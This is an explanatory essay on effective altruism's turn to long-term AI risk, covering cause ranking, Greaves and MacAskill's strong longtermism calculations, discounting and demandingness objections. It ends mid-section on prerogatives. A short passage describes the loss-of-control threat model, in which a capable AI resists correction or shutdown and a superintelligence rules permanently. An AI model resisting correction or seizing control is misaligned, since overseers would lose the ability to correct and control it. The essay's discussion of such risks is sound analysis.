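# Effective altruism and its critics: the philosophical case for and against prioritising long-term risks from technology

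## What does effective altruism hold, and how did it come to AI?

Effective altruism is the project of using evidence and reason to work out how to benefit others as much as possible, and acting on the result. The name also refers to a movement of donors, researchers and charities that took shape in the late 2000s and early 2010s. Its members at first worked mostly on global poverty, and many still do. But a growing share of them came to think they could do the most good by reducing long-term risks from technology, above all from advanced AI. That conclusion has far more critics than the project itself, and one can accept the project without accepting the conclusion.

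### What the definition claims

The definition comes from the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, and the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement without directing it. MacAskill (2017), in *Effective Altruism*, calls the project's aims welfarist, impartial and maximising. A welfarist measures good by how well lives go, and does not value art or biodiversity for their own sake. Impartiality means that everyone's welfare counts equally, so if two people swapped lives, one good and one bad, the outcome would be neither better nor worse. Maximising means looking for the option that does the most good with the money or time available, and the gaps between options can be very large. Pummer and MacAskill (2019), in *Effective Altruism*, cite an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that bednets prevent a death from malaria for about $3,500,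 and report that the US government typically spends around $9.5 million to save a life.

Effective altruism is less strict about evidence than some critics suppose. MacAskill (2019), in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, points out that no randomised trial could establish the probability of human extinction over the next two centuries, and he accepts theoretical models and careful argument as well as data. The movement would probably have stayed with causes such as malaria bednets if it had trusted only trials.

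### Ranking causes

Effective altruists compare whole problems before they compare charities, using three tests. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, defines the tests so that one can multiply their results together. Scale is how much better the world would be if someone solved the problem. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the fraction of the problem that doubling the effort would solve. Neglectedness depends on how much money and work the problem already attracts, which matters because the first people to work on a problem tend to take the easiest opportunities.

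Suppose a disease costs a million years of healthy life annually, the world spends $10 million a year on it, and doubling that spending would remove 1% of the harm. The extra $10 million would then buy 10,000 healthy years, at $1,000 each. If the world were spending only $1 million, and doubling it still removed 1% of the harm, each healthy year would cost $100. Other things equal, an extra dollar does ten times as much good on a problem with a tenth of the funding.

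Other things are seldom equal, and the 1% is usually a guess. 80,000 Hours concedes that tractability is typically the hardest of the three to score, and that a narrowly drawn problem ("malaria") will tend to beat a broad one ("global health") that contains it. Scoring scale involves a larger judgement, because the organisation measures it from the standpoint of longtermism, the view that making the far future go better is one of the most important moral tasks people face today. In its scoring table, a 1% reduction in the risk of extinction counts the same as saving a billion years of healthy life every year, an equivalence that the organisation describes as very uncertain and as its own judgement call. In 2016, according to *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, the tests scored risks from AI more than a thousand times higher than health in the developing world. Someone who gives less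 weight to future generations can apply the same tests and get a different ranking.

Work to prevent a rare disaster will often turn out to have made no difference, so comparing it with distributing bednets requires a way to value a small chance of success. The usual method is to calculate expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose one programme is certain to save 10 lives, while another has a 1% chance of saving 2,000 and a 99% chance of saving nobody. The first has an expected value of 10 lives and the second has 0.01 × 2,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 20, so the second ranks higher even though it will almost certainly save nobody. 80,000 Hours scores problems this way, treating a 10% chance of solving a whole problem as equal to a certain 10% reduction in it, though it grants that a risk-averse person might not value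 the two equally. The serious disputes are about cases where the chance is as small as one in a billion and the payoff is proportionally larger.

### What is best and what is required

The claim that people must give is stronger than the claim that whoever gives should give where the money does most good. The philosopher Peter Singer made a famous argument for the stronger claim in 1972. He argued that if it is right to ruin one's clothes to save a drowning child, it is also right to give up comforts to save lives abroad, because distance makes no moral difference.

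The official definition leaves Singer's claim out. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders that MacAskill reports, 80% said that the definition should not include any requirement to sacrifice. It leaves out even the modest claim about where to give, partly because a person who has already given a great deal might reasonably want to spend something on a less effective charity that is dear to her. Ordinary members seem to feel more bound than the definition would have them: when a 2017 survey asked 1,843 of them whether they saw effective altruism more as an obligation or an opportunity, 56.5% chose duty or obligation and 37.7% chose opportunity. (Anyone could answer, so the figures are only suggestive.)

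Moral philosophers distinguish the best option from the required one. Running into a burning house to save two strangers may be the best thing a passer-by could do, yet few would blame her for calling the fire brigade and staying outside. On the common view she has a prerogative, a moral permission to give her own life and projects more weight than they have from an impartial standpoint. Sometimes it is also wrong to bring about the best outcome. A surgeon who killed a healthy patient and used the organs to save five others might increase total welfare but would still do wrong, because the prohibition on killing is a side-constraint, which holds even when breaking it would do more good. Pummer and MacAskill include this limit in their definition, on which effective altruists try to do the most good "without violating constraints".

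Total utilitarianism holds that an outcome is better the more total welfare it contains, and that we ought to bring about the best outcome. It recognises no fundamental permission to do less than the best (a prerogative) and no fundamental limit on what we may do to achieve it (a side-constraint). It also counts the welfare of a newly created happy person just as it counts a gain to someone who already exists. Effective altruism does not officially assume total utilitarianism, though 52.8% of respondents to the 2017 survey said they leaned towards utilitarianism.

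Effective altruism is hard to refute because it officially asserts no duties. But for the same reason, it doesn't by itself imply that anyone should fund AI research. That conclusion requires further claims about value, probability and the future, and those claims can be wrong.

### From global poverty to AI

The movement's first institutions dealt with poverty. As The Standard's *Effective Altruism* recounts, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance in 2007 to start GiveWell, which judges charities by how much good they do, while older evaluators had looked at overheads and executive pay. Two years later MacAskill and Toby Ord, both philosophers at Oxford, launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. The movement's name dates from 3 December 2011, when seventeen people voted on what to call the new Centre for Effective Altruism. Three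 of those voters, Ord, MacAskill and Nick Beckstead, each went on to write a major work of longtermism, so the turn to the far future came from people involved early on rather than from outsiders.

The central argument is older than the name. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered how many people could live if civilisation spread to the stars, and concluded that a utilitarian should care much less about reaching that future quickly than about reaching it at all. His "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013) proposed, as a rule of thumb, maximising the chance that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or any other event that permanently destroys most of the value the future could have had. Beckstead's doctoral thesis of the same year, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, defended the argument at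 length and widened it to include other ways people today might change the path of civilisation over millions of years, without causing or preventing its end.

None of this singles out AI. That focus owes much to the rationalists, an online community around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Since the 2000s, he has warned that a superintelligence, an artificial system that far outperforms humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, could wipe out humanity. The rationalist and effective altruist communities shared many members. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord assessed the risks one by one, from asteroids to engineered pandemics, and judged AI to be the largest. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill presented longtermism to a general audience and worried as much about the values a civilisation might get stuck with as about its survival.

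Effective altruism's funding and its members' priorities shifted toward AI more slowly than the books might suggest. In 2017, on MacAskill's figures, 41% of surveyed members named extreme poverty as their top cause and 16% named AI. Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest grant-maker, spent 42% of its grants that year on global health and development and 15% on AI risk. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalls joining in 2019, when the organisation was building up a team to check the case for focusing on AI, and sums up the hypotheses under investigation with the slogan "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad."

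"Bad" covers two different outcomes. In the first, people lose control to AI systems whose goals differ from those their developers intended. A sufficiently capable system would have reason to resist correction or shutdown, because either would stop it reaching its goals. If it exceeded human abilities by enough, people might be unable to stop it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024) takes one of the bleakest views, with the institute's research scientists expecting an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. The worry has long since spread beyond the movement. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned publicly in November 2026 that humanity could lose control of a superintelligence.

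The other outcome is a lasting dictatorship built on AI. In this case the AI systems obey, and the danger comes from whoever gives the orders. Dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse, defect or revolt, and every dictator eventually dies. AI systems that could do all these people's work would end that dependence, and systems that kept enforcing a dictator's wishes after the dictator's death might keep the regime going. Such a regime could count as an existential catastrophe without killing many people, if it were bad enough and never ended. A technique that makes AI reliably obedient helps against the first outcome but could make this one worse.

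### The movement in 2025 and 2026

Several of the institutions in this history have since closed or changed their names. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford closed in 2024. Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which worked on the philosophy and economics of doing good, closed in July 2025, according to 80,000 Hours' *How to make a difference*. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving. In the *EA Organisation Updates thread* (2026), it reports directing over $1 billion in 2025, more than in any earlier year. The Centre for Effective Altruism decided against winding down or renaming itself. Its programmes shrank in 2023 and 2024, after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by the movement's best-known donor, but the number of people taking part grew by 20–25% during 2025, according to its *Building sustainable momentum*.

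Some people from the movement now work in the AI industry. Karnofsky is at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to help design Claude's character there. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he is not part of the movement. But the company's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, and effective altruists expect some of that money to reach causes they favour.

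How far effective altruism has become an AI movement depends on whether one measures emphasis or money. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre, says in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that AI safety now gets the most emphasis of any cause, but that global health and development has for years received much more money. He has an obvious interest in saying so while the White House attacks the movement over AI, though the 2017 grants fit his account. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), MacAskill rejects both the view that effective altruism is a fading legacy and the proposal to return to its classic causes. He wants it to go further into AI and take on the whole transition to a society with AI as capable as people, including neglected questions such as the welfare of AI systems and their powers of persuasion. He is now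 at the research group Forethought, and in its *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026) he discusses what donors should fund besides preventing an AI takeover.

### The premises in dispute

Many critics of this turn have no quarrel with effective altruism as such. The blogger nescio13 (2026), in *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen’s Future*, a regular critic of MacAskill, reminds readers that the target is only longtermism. What divides the two sides is mostly the set of further premises that lead from the definition to AI:

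- That an act would do the most good is a strong reason to do it, perhaps a duty, even at great cost to oneself.
- Small benefits to very many people can add up to more than a large benefit to a few.
- It is a loss if people who would have had good lives never come to exist.
- A tiny chance of an enormous benefit is worth its full expected value.
- People today can tell, at least roughly, which actions would make the far future better.
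- Existential risk is high now but will fall and stay low, so that a humanity that survives this period can expect a long future.
- An AI catastrophe is likely enough to worry about, and money can make it less likely.
- Donors may rank causes by welfare alone, giving no separate weight to justice or to who holds power.

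## What is the argument for putting the far future first?

*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) combines most of these premises into one argument for strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important decisions. The paper is now the first essay in *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025), a collection whose contributors include critics of the view. The estimates below come from the 2021 working paper.

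### What the thesis claims

Greaves and MacAskill mainly defend the axiological version of the view, which concerns what is best, not what is required. It consists of two claims, both limited to the most important decisions people face today. First, every option that is near-best overall is near-best for the far future. Second, every such option does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

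In this argument, the far future means everything from about a hundred years from now onward. The argument is about how a society or a donor should spend money that could go to any cause, and which career a person should choose. How good an option is depends on its expected value given the information available at the time, because nobody can observe the long-run results before deciding.

Both clauses follow from a simpler claim about the ratio of benefits. The largest far-future benefit we can get without doing net harm in the near future is, on this claim, many times greater than the largest near-future benefit we can get. Suppose the first is worth 100 units and the second is worth 1. The best option overall must then be worth at least 100, so any option within 10% of the best is worth at least 90. At most 1 of those units can be a near-future benefit, which leaves at least 89 in the far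 future. The option therefore comes close to the far-future maximum, and nearly all the good it does is far-future good. (For the first clause, the proof sets aside options that do net harm in the near future. A ruinous sacrifice today might buy the largest far-future benefit of all and still be a poor option overall.)

The argument needs only one option whose far-future benefits are far greater than the most good that money can do in the near future. Greaves and MacAskill use bednets as the near-future benchmark, at about $4,000 per life saved, or 0.025 lives per $100. They admit that some more speculative project might do more good than bednets, and they leave aside charities for farmed animals. They also ignore any effects bednets have after the first century. They think it would be a suspicious coincidence if the best way to help people now were also the best way to help people in a million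 years.

### How many lives are at stake

A typical mammal species lasts roughly a million years, and *Homo sapiens* has existed for a little over 200,000. At ten billion lives a century, a million years would contain a hundred trillion (10¹⁴) lives. In *Summary*, a digest of the paper, Thornley gets the same expected number by assuming a 0.1% chance that humanity survives until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, a billion years from now.

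The number of future lives could be far larger if people leave the Earth. Greaves and MacAskill cite estimates of 10²⁷ lives for a civilisation that fills the solar system, 10³⁶ for one that fills the Milky Way, and 10⁴⁵ if conscious digital minds live there too. The largest possibilities dominate the expected number of lives even when they are very unlikely. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number, while a one-in-a-trillion chance of filling the Milky Way adds 10²⁴ to it.

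In their view, any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future lives is at least 10²⁴. They accept that many readers will distrust a case that depends on small chances of space settlement, so they repeat each calculation with two lower figures. The "low" estimate of 10¹⁸ corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance of filling the solar system. Only the "restricted" estimate of 10¹⁴ gives no weight to space settlement or digital minds. Even on that estimate, the coming century would contain 0.01% of all future lives.

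The expected number of future lives could, however, be much smaller than the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ if technology keeps the risk of extinction high in every century to come. Other mammal species died out from natural causes, and a species that invents new ways to destroy itself may not last as long as they did.

### Effects that last

A vast future matters to a choice today only if the choice affects it. Most effects of most actions become impossible to predict after a few decades, and their expected value may shrink so fast that the near future counts for more. Greaves and MacAskill call this the washing-out hypothesis. They accept it for many decisions but think there are exceptions.

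The exceptions involve persistent states, which are conditions that the world, once in them, will probably stay in for an extremely long time. Suppose the world may soon settle into either of two such states, and one is much better than the other. If something we do now changes the odds, the expected effect lasts as long as the state does. We don't need to predict the details of life in the year 50,000, as long as we can tell which state would be better.

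Extinction is the clearest example of a permanent outcome, because humans are not going to evolve a second time. Rule by a superintelligence might be another, whether it served its own goals or those of a dead dictator. It could copy itself and watch for every sign of revolt, so Greaves and MacAskill conclude that its rule might last as long as civilisation. This is much less certain than the permanence of extinction. Every human regime has been open to overthrow, so the claim can't be tested against history, and their paper supports it with a short argument and a reference to an unpublished manuscript.

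The AI example has one advantage over extinction, which is that the case for preventing a bad outcome need not depend on whether adding happy people to the world is good. A civilisation under a bad superintelligence could still be very populous, and preventing that outcome would then improve lives that were going to exist anyway.

### AI compared with bednets

Greaves and MacAskill estimate that the chance of AI causing a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction in the coming century is 0.1% or more. They also estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert at least 1% of that risk. One per cent of 0.1% is one in 100,000. A billion dollars is ten million lots of $100, so each $100 would lower the probability of catastrophe by at least one in a trillion.

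The last step is to multiply by the number of lives at stake. If there are 10²⁴ future lives, spending $100 on AI work does as much good as saving a trillion people. With 10¹⁸ future lives, the figure is a million people, and with 10¹⁴ it is 100. Spending $100 on bednets saves 0.025 lives, so AI work does 4,000 times as much good even on the lowest estimate.

Of the two percentages, the probability of catastrophe has more evidence behind it, because AI researchers have been surveyed about it. The median answer among 352 of them, in results published in 2018, was 5%, and the calculation uses a fiftieth of that. The paper concedes that "there is no hard quantitative evidence" on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, and the 1% for the effect of the money is its authors' own judgement. They made that estimate when the field was much smaller. Open Philanthropy, then the only major foundation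 with a focus on these risks, was spending under $30 million a year on them, and each extra dollar should buy less safety as spending grows.

Greaves and MacAskill give one set of numbers under which bednets do more good than reducing the risk of catastrophe. They use the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ lives, lower the assumed risk of catastrophe to 0.001%, and assume that $1 billion averts only 0.001% of that risk. Each $100 spent on reducing the risk is then worth 0.001 lives, and bednets do 25 times as much good.

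This result depends on all three pessimistic assumptions. If the money averted 1% of the smaller risk, $100 would be worth one life. If the risk were 0.1% and the money averted only 0.001% of it, $100 would be worth 0.1 lives, four times the figure for bednets. With both percentages at their lowest but 10¹⁸ lives at stake, $100 would be worth 10 lives. On the restricted estimate and a 0.1% risk, a billion dollars would match bednets if it removed one part in 400,000 of the risk.

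Greaves and MacAskill consider it unreasonable to be so pessimistic about everything at once, though they grant that others disagree. They seem right about anyone who thinks the money helps a little. But a critic may think AI safety spending is as likely to raise the risk as to lower it, perhaps because it helps companies build more powerful systems. She would then expect no reduction in risk, and so no benefit from the spending, even with 10²⁴ future lives at stake.

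### Asteroids and pandemics

The numbers for asteroids have a firmer basis. By 2012, NASA's Spaceguard Survey had cost $71 million and tracked more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide. Greaves and MacAskill assume that a collision with an asteroid at least ten kilometres wide would have a 1% chance of ending humanity, and that advance warning would reduce this chance by a twentieth. Finding the remaining asteroids of that size might cost another $1.2 billion. The chance that one of them hits the Earth in the next century is about one in 150 million, so the search would lower the risk of extinction by one in 300 billion.

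For pandemics, Greaves and MacAskill start with a one-in-22,000 risk of extinction over the next century. This is the average of two published estimates and leaves out a third, much higher one. They assume that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut this risk by 1%, or about one in 2.2 million. The table shows what they calculate $100 buys, in lives saved or the equivalent.

| Use of $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
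|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Spaceguard Survey (already done) | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bednets (near-future benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the restricted estimate, the Spaceguard Survey was more cost-effective than bednets, but it can't be funded again, and further asteroid work is about 800 times less cost-effective than bednets. Pandemic preparedness is only slightly less cost-effective than bednets. A cheaper programme aimed at the most dangerous pathogens might well be more cost-effective, because the $250 billion is a high estimate of the cost of improving health systems in general.

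That leaves AI as the only option still open that beats bednets on all three estimates, and the evidence for it is the weakest of any option. If we give no weight to space settlement or digital minds, the case for strong longtermism currently rests mostly on AI. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a critique of arguments for existential risk from AI, points out that if those arguments fail, the case for longtermism may weaken too, and poverty, global health and climate change may become more attractive causes by comparison.

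Greaves and MacAskill offer a fallback for readers who doubt all these projects. Society could fund research into which projects would work, or it could invest the money and spend it when a good opportunity appears. A dollar that grows at 5% a year becomes about $17,000 in two centuries. To defeat the argument on grounds of tractability, a critic has to make the strong claim that nothing available now would help and that almost certainly nothing ever will. Investing for the future does have risks, though, since the fund's later trustees might spend the money on something else.

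### How far the argument reaches

A longtermist can accept these calculations without thinking that we should base every decision on the far future. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney 2023, also a chapter in the 2025 volume) distinguishes a modest form of the view from an ambitious one.

Minimal longtermism is the view that philanthropists, some policymakers and talented people choosing careers should do more to address a few technological risks, such as those from AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. Less than 2% of world GDP might be enough, because the standard estimates describe what the next dollar would achieve today, not after the world had spent a trillion.

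Expansive longtermism goes further in each respect. It holds that there are many different ways to improve the far future, that effects on the far future should decide nearly every choice nearly everyone makes, and that both claims would remain true even if more than half of world GDP were already spent on improving it.

Greaves and Tarsney think the standard argument supports only the minimal form. Extinction, they argue, is a persistent state, so there is an obvious mechanism by which preventing it has lasting effects, whereas most other plans for the far future depend on long and speculative chains of cause and effect. Faster economic growth, for example, might carry humanity through a dangerous period more quickly, but it might also bring advanced AI before anyone knows how to control it. They don't rule out the expansive form, but they find the arguments for it much weaker.

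If only the minimal form of longtermism is true, the name may be misleading. It would be more informative to say that technological risks to humanity's survival are extremely important. The name also tempts donors to fund other projects with distant aims and little chance of success.

### Do people matter less the later they live?

All the calculations so far count a life in the distant future the same as a life today. Economists often discount future benefits, and some of their reasons are uncontroversial. Future people may be richer, so an extra dollar would do less for them, or they may not exist at all. Pure time preference is a further discount that gives welfare less weight merely because it comes later. Greaves and MacAskill call a zero rate of pure time preference "near-essential" to their argument, and say even a modest positive rate would defeat it.

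A small annual discount rate compounds to an enormous discount over thousands of years. Mogensen considers a rate of 1% a year in *Moral demands and the far future*. Over 5,000 years, this compounds to a factor of about 4 × 10²¹. Sparing one living person a one-in-a-million risk of death would then be worth about as much as preventing 4 × 10¹⁵ deaths 5,000 years from now, which is hundreds of thousands of times the world's present population.

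On the restricted estimate, the same rate makes AI spending worth less than bednets. If ten billion people live in each century, a 1% annual discount shrinks the future from 10¹⁴ lives to the equivalent of about 10¹⁰, most of them in the next hundred years. AI spending is then worth about 0.01 lives per $100, less than half as much as bednets. At 0.1% a year it is worth about 0.1 lives, four times as much as bednets but hardly the overwhelming difference that strong longtermism requires.

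Someone who discounts the future may still have reason to pay for AI safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models extinction risk from AI. In the model, a planner who cares less about the future will give up less consumption to remove the risk, but still gives up a substantial share in some versions where the risk looks almost negligible, especially when the discount rate is low and AI makes the economy grow fast.

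The case for a zero discount rate is that the moral importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens, as Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley hold in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*. Most moral philosophers agree. Economists are more divided. In a survey of two hundred specialists that Mogensen cites, 38% favoured a rate of 0.1% a year or less.

Many people outside philosophy reject equal concern for the distant future, an objection one participant raises in *strong longtermism is simply correct*, an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum. The reply is that strong longtermism holds even if future people count for only 0.001% as much as present people. That is true on the two higher estimates, but on the restricted one it reduces 100 lives per $100 to the equivalent of 0.001, which is fewer than bednets save. A fixed reduction still weakens the case for the far future much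 less than an annual rate does, because it doesn't compound. It also has a better rationale, since people may owe more to their contemporaries, as they do to their families, without thinking that a death matters less because of its date.

Economists have a stronger argument for discounting than an appeal to common opinion. In a model that goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1928, each generation inherits some capital, consumes part of it and invests the rest for its successors. Mogensen uses a version in which a generation that wants to maximise total welfare over time should save roughly (r − δ)/(ηr) of its output. Here r is the return on capital, δ is the annual chance of extinction, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With a return of 4%, a 0.1% chance of extinction and η equal to 1, the generation should save 97.5% of its output. People today would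 have to live on a fortieth of what they produce, for the sake of descendants much richer than they are.

Economists including Kenneth Arrow and William Nordhaus take results like this as a reason to add pure time preference to δ. But a rate of 1% a year still leaves the required saving at 72.5% of output. Reducing it to a quarter requires a rate of 2.9%, at which one death today counts for more than a million deaths five centuries from now.

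Raising η instead also lowers the required saving, because it gives more weight to the present generation being poorer than later ones. But it also demands more of rich people alive today. If η is 2, someone who lives on $36,000 a year must give up as much as half of it to spare a person on $360 a year a 1% loss.

The model is crude, and its critics object that it leaves out productivity growth that doesn't come from saving. More realistic versions give lower figures, though one from the 1960s still required saving up to 50% of net income. Derek Parfit's reply, which Mogensen endorses, does not depend on the model's details. He argues that the absurd result comes from assuming that each generation must do whatever maximises total welfare. Without that assumption, we can count future people fully and still limit the sacrifice that anyone may demand on their behalf. Similarly, philosophers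 who find Singer's demands excessive don't conclude that the welfare of the distant poor is worth less than it seems.

This is a good defence of a zero rate, and so of the claim that the best options are those that help the far future most. But it depends on weakening the link between what is best and what people must do, and longtermists need that link to argue that donors and governments are wrong to put the present first.

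## Does the argument demand too much of people?

The modern debate about whether people must do what is best, or close to it, begins with Singer's *Famine, Affluence and Morality* (1972), which introduced the drowning child argument. Singer's principle is that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing "anything of comparable moral importance", we ought to do it.

Singer's principle requires people to keep giving until they face real hardship. Someone who spends $4,000 on bednets can expect to save a life, and another $4,000 would save another. She must continue until a further gift would mean giving up something about as important as what it prevents. Singer also offered a weaker version, under which we must prevent only very bad things, and only when we can do so without giving up anything morally significant. That version would let a parent pay for a child's upbringing, though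 probably not for a second home.

Bernard Williams thought impartial maximising had a deeper problem than how much it demands. In "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), he argued that people live by projects and commitments of their own. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of lecture notes on Williams, gives the example of a parent looking after a son. The boy is not the neediest child in the world, and someone concerned with children in general would spend less time on him. For a utilitarian, the parent's commitment is one source of welfare among billions, and the parent must drop it whenever doing so would produce more welfare overall. Williams called this demand "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity", because it cuts a person off from the convictions behind his actions.

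One of Williams's examples is George, an out-of-work chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a keener chemist will take the job and make faster progress. On a utilitarian calculation, George should accept. Williams objected that the calculation gives no special weight to the fact that George himself would be developing the weapons.

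### Whether to give and where to give

Effective altruists can reply that they don't tell anyone to neglect their children. Their official definition of effective altruism concerns where money does the most good once someone has decided to give it. A donor who has set aside $4,000 for charity gives up the same amount whichever charity she chooses, so she can hardly complain that the advice demands too much of her.

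This reply works as long as following the advice is optional, but some philosophers think it can be obligatory. Theron Pummer argued in "Whether and Where to Give" (2016) that even if a person is permitted to keep her money, she can do wrong by giving it to the less effective of two charities. Joe Horton developed the idea in "The All or Nothing Problem" (2017). In his example, a collapsing building is about to crush two children. A bystander can save neither, or she can save one or both by sacrificing both her arms. Most people think she may walk away because the sacrifice is so great. They also think it would be wrong to make that sacrifice and save only one child, because she could save the other without any further sacrifice.

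Together these verdicts seem to imply that a bystander who won't save both children should save neither, which is absurd. Horton avoids this conclusion by arguing that the loss of her arms excuses her only if she is unwilling to bear it. If she would bear it to save one child, she has no excuse for leaving the other, so she must save both.

If we add to this the claim that AI work does thousands of times as much good as bednets, it follows that a donor who spends $4,000 on bednets acts wrongly, while her neighbour, who was never going to give and spends the same amount on a holiday, does not. This conclusion is uncomfortable, and few effective altruists would tell the donor that she had acted wrongly.

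There are good reasons to doubt that the duty reaches this far. Saving both children helps the child whom the bystander would have saved anyway, so that child has no objection, but moving $4,000 from bednets to AI work leaves somebody to die of malaria. The duty also applies only when both options are equally hard for the giver, and a woman whose sister died of malaria may find it much harder to give to anything else. Thomas Sinclair, in "Are We Conditionally Obligated to Be Effective Altruists?" (2018), also disputes the inference from rescues to charity. A conditional duty looks secure when one malaria charity saves more children than another, but much less secure when the choice is between causes.

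### The stakes-sensitivity argument

Greaves and MacAskill take a different route. They want to establish deontic strong longtermism, which turns the axiological claims about the best options into claims about what people ought to choose. Their argument has two premises:

- When the stakes are very high, there are no serious side-constraints and the agent's prerogatives are comparatively minor, she ought to choose a near-best option.
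- In the most important decisions people face today, the stakes are very high, there are no serious side-constraints and the prerogatives are comparatively minor.

It follows that people ought to choose near-best options in these decisions. If axiological strong longtermism is true, these near-best options are the ones that do the most for the far future.

The general principle in the first premise is modest, and Greaves and MacAskill note that it resembles Singer's weaker version. Their principle is compatible with the views that a mother may always save her own child, whatever else is at stake, and that torture is always wrong. They add that their argument could not excuse atrocities, partly because some other option will nearly always do about as much long-term good. For example, France could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror.

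They support the principle with Kant's view that one may not lie even to save a friend's life, which most people find too rigid. They also cite wartime, when people plausibly lose their ordinary permission to buy luxuries, live with their families and even avoid serious danger. But the comparison with war supports a stronger conclusion than they need. If a war can override someone's permission to stay out of danger, and the far future matters more than any war, it is hard to see why people should lose only minor prerogatives.

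The claim about present decisions is most plausible for a donor whose total giving is fixed, since she loses nothing by funding AI work instead of bednets. Greaves and MacAskill also apply it to careers, where they admit that following it may involve some sacrifice. They are less sure how much a person or a society should give in total. They claim that the stakes are very high "at least" on the two larger estimates of the number of future lives. On the restricted estimate, only AI work keeps a large advantage over bednets.

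In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen criticises an earlier wording of the general principle, which he calls the Stakes Principle. On this wording, when the stakes are high, constraints and prerogatives tend to be insignificant, so one ought to do what is best. If "high" means high enough to outweigh the constraints and prerogatives, the principle is true by definition and settles no actual case. If it means only that a lot of value is at stake, Mogensen thinks a well-known example refutes the principle. Jones is trapped under electrical equipment in a television transmitter room and is getting painful shocks. Nobody can free him without interrupting a World Cup match that has an hour to run. Many people think we ought to save him no matter how many viewers are watching. Yet each viewer's enjoyment has some value, so the total value at stake can be made arbitrarily large by adding viewers.

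One might answer that saving Jones is also the better outcome, however many people are watching. Mogensen replies that it is better to spare many people a pain slightly milder than Jones's than to spare Jones. It is better still to spare far more people a pain slightly milder than that, and so on down to the annoyance of missing a match. If "better than" carries over from each step to the next, leaving Jones where he is must be better once enough people are watching.

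"Ought to do this instead of that" does not carry over from one pair of options to the next in the same way, so we may still have a duty to save him. In Mogensen's example, a runaway train is heading for five people. One ought to divert it onto a single person, killing her, instead of letting the five die. One also ought to let the five die instead of pushing her into the train's path and leaving her with a life barely worth living. But it doesn't follow that one ought to divert the train instead of pushing her, because she would be better off injured than dead.

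The 2021 wording of the principle is narrower, but it still implies that the rescuers should leave Jones where he is, because leaving the match on breaks no side-constraint and the rescuers' own interests are not at stake. Longtermists can fairly say that AI work is about saving lives, not entertainment, and Mogensen concedes that the triviality of the benefits is not the main issue. He relies more on the point that choices about the far future change who will exist, so a worse choice may be worse for nobody.

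Charlotte Unruh makes a more basic objection in her chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*. She denies that people have a general duty to do the most good, even one limited by personal prerogatives. On her view people should help others often enough, but they have latitude about whom to help and how, even when a better option would require little sacrifice. The philosopher Richard Chappell replies in *In defense of stakes sensitivity* (2025) with a case in which helping requires no sacrifice. Someone is drowning, and an onlooker's finger rests on a button that would send a robot lifeguard. The onlooker could not decently refuse to press it on the ground that the rescue would do nothing for music, his chosen cause. If a second button supported the arts and only one of the two could work, some people might let him choose the arts over a single life, but Chappell thinks nobody should let him choose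 the arts over preventing a genocide.

These cases make it hard to believe that people may choose freely however much is at stake. They are less help in choosing between AI work and bednets, because the buttons are certain to work and no one dies from going without a concert, whereas AI work may fail and people die without bednets. Chappell also argues that even if there is no duty to do the most good, a good person wants to do more than avoid blame, and the size of the far future gives her more reason to help it. This view is plausible and not too demanding, but it doesn't imply that a donor who buys bednets acts wrongly.

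### How large a prerogative would have to be

Suppose people do have a general duty to do good, and prerogatives limit it. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler proposed that each person may give her own interests extra weight. Mogensen states a simple version as a formula, on which a person has a duty to do something only if it maximises

V = (her own welfare) + (1/k) × (the total welfare of everyone else),

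where k is a fixed number greater than 1. If k is 1,000, she need not die to save 999 strangers, but she must die to save 1,001.

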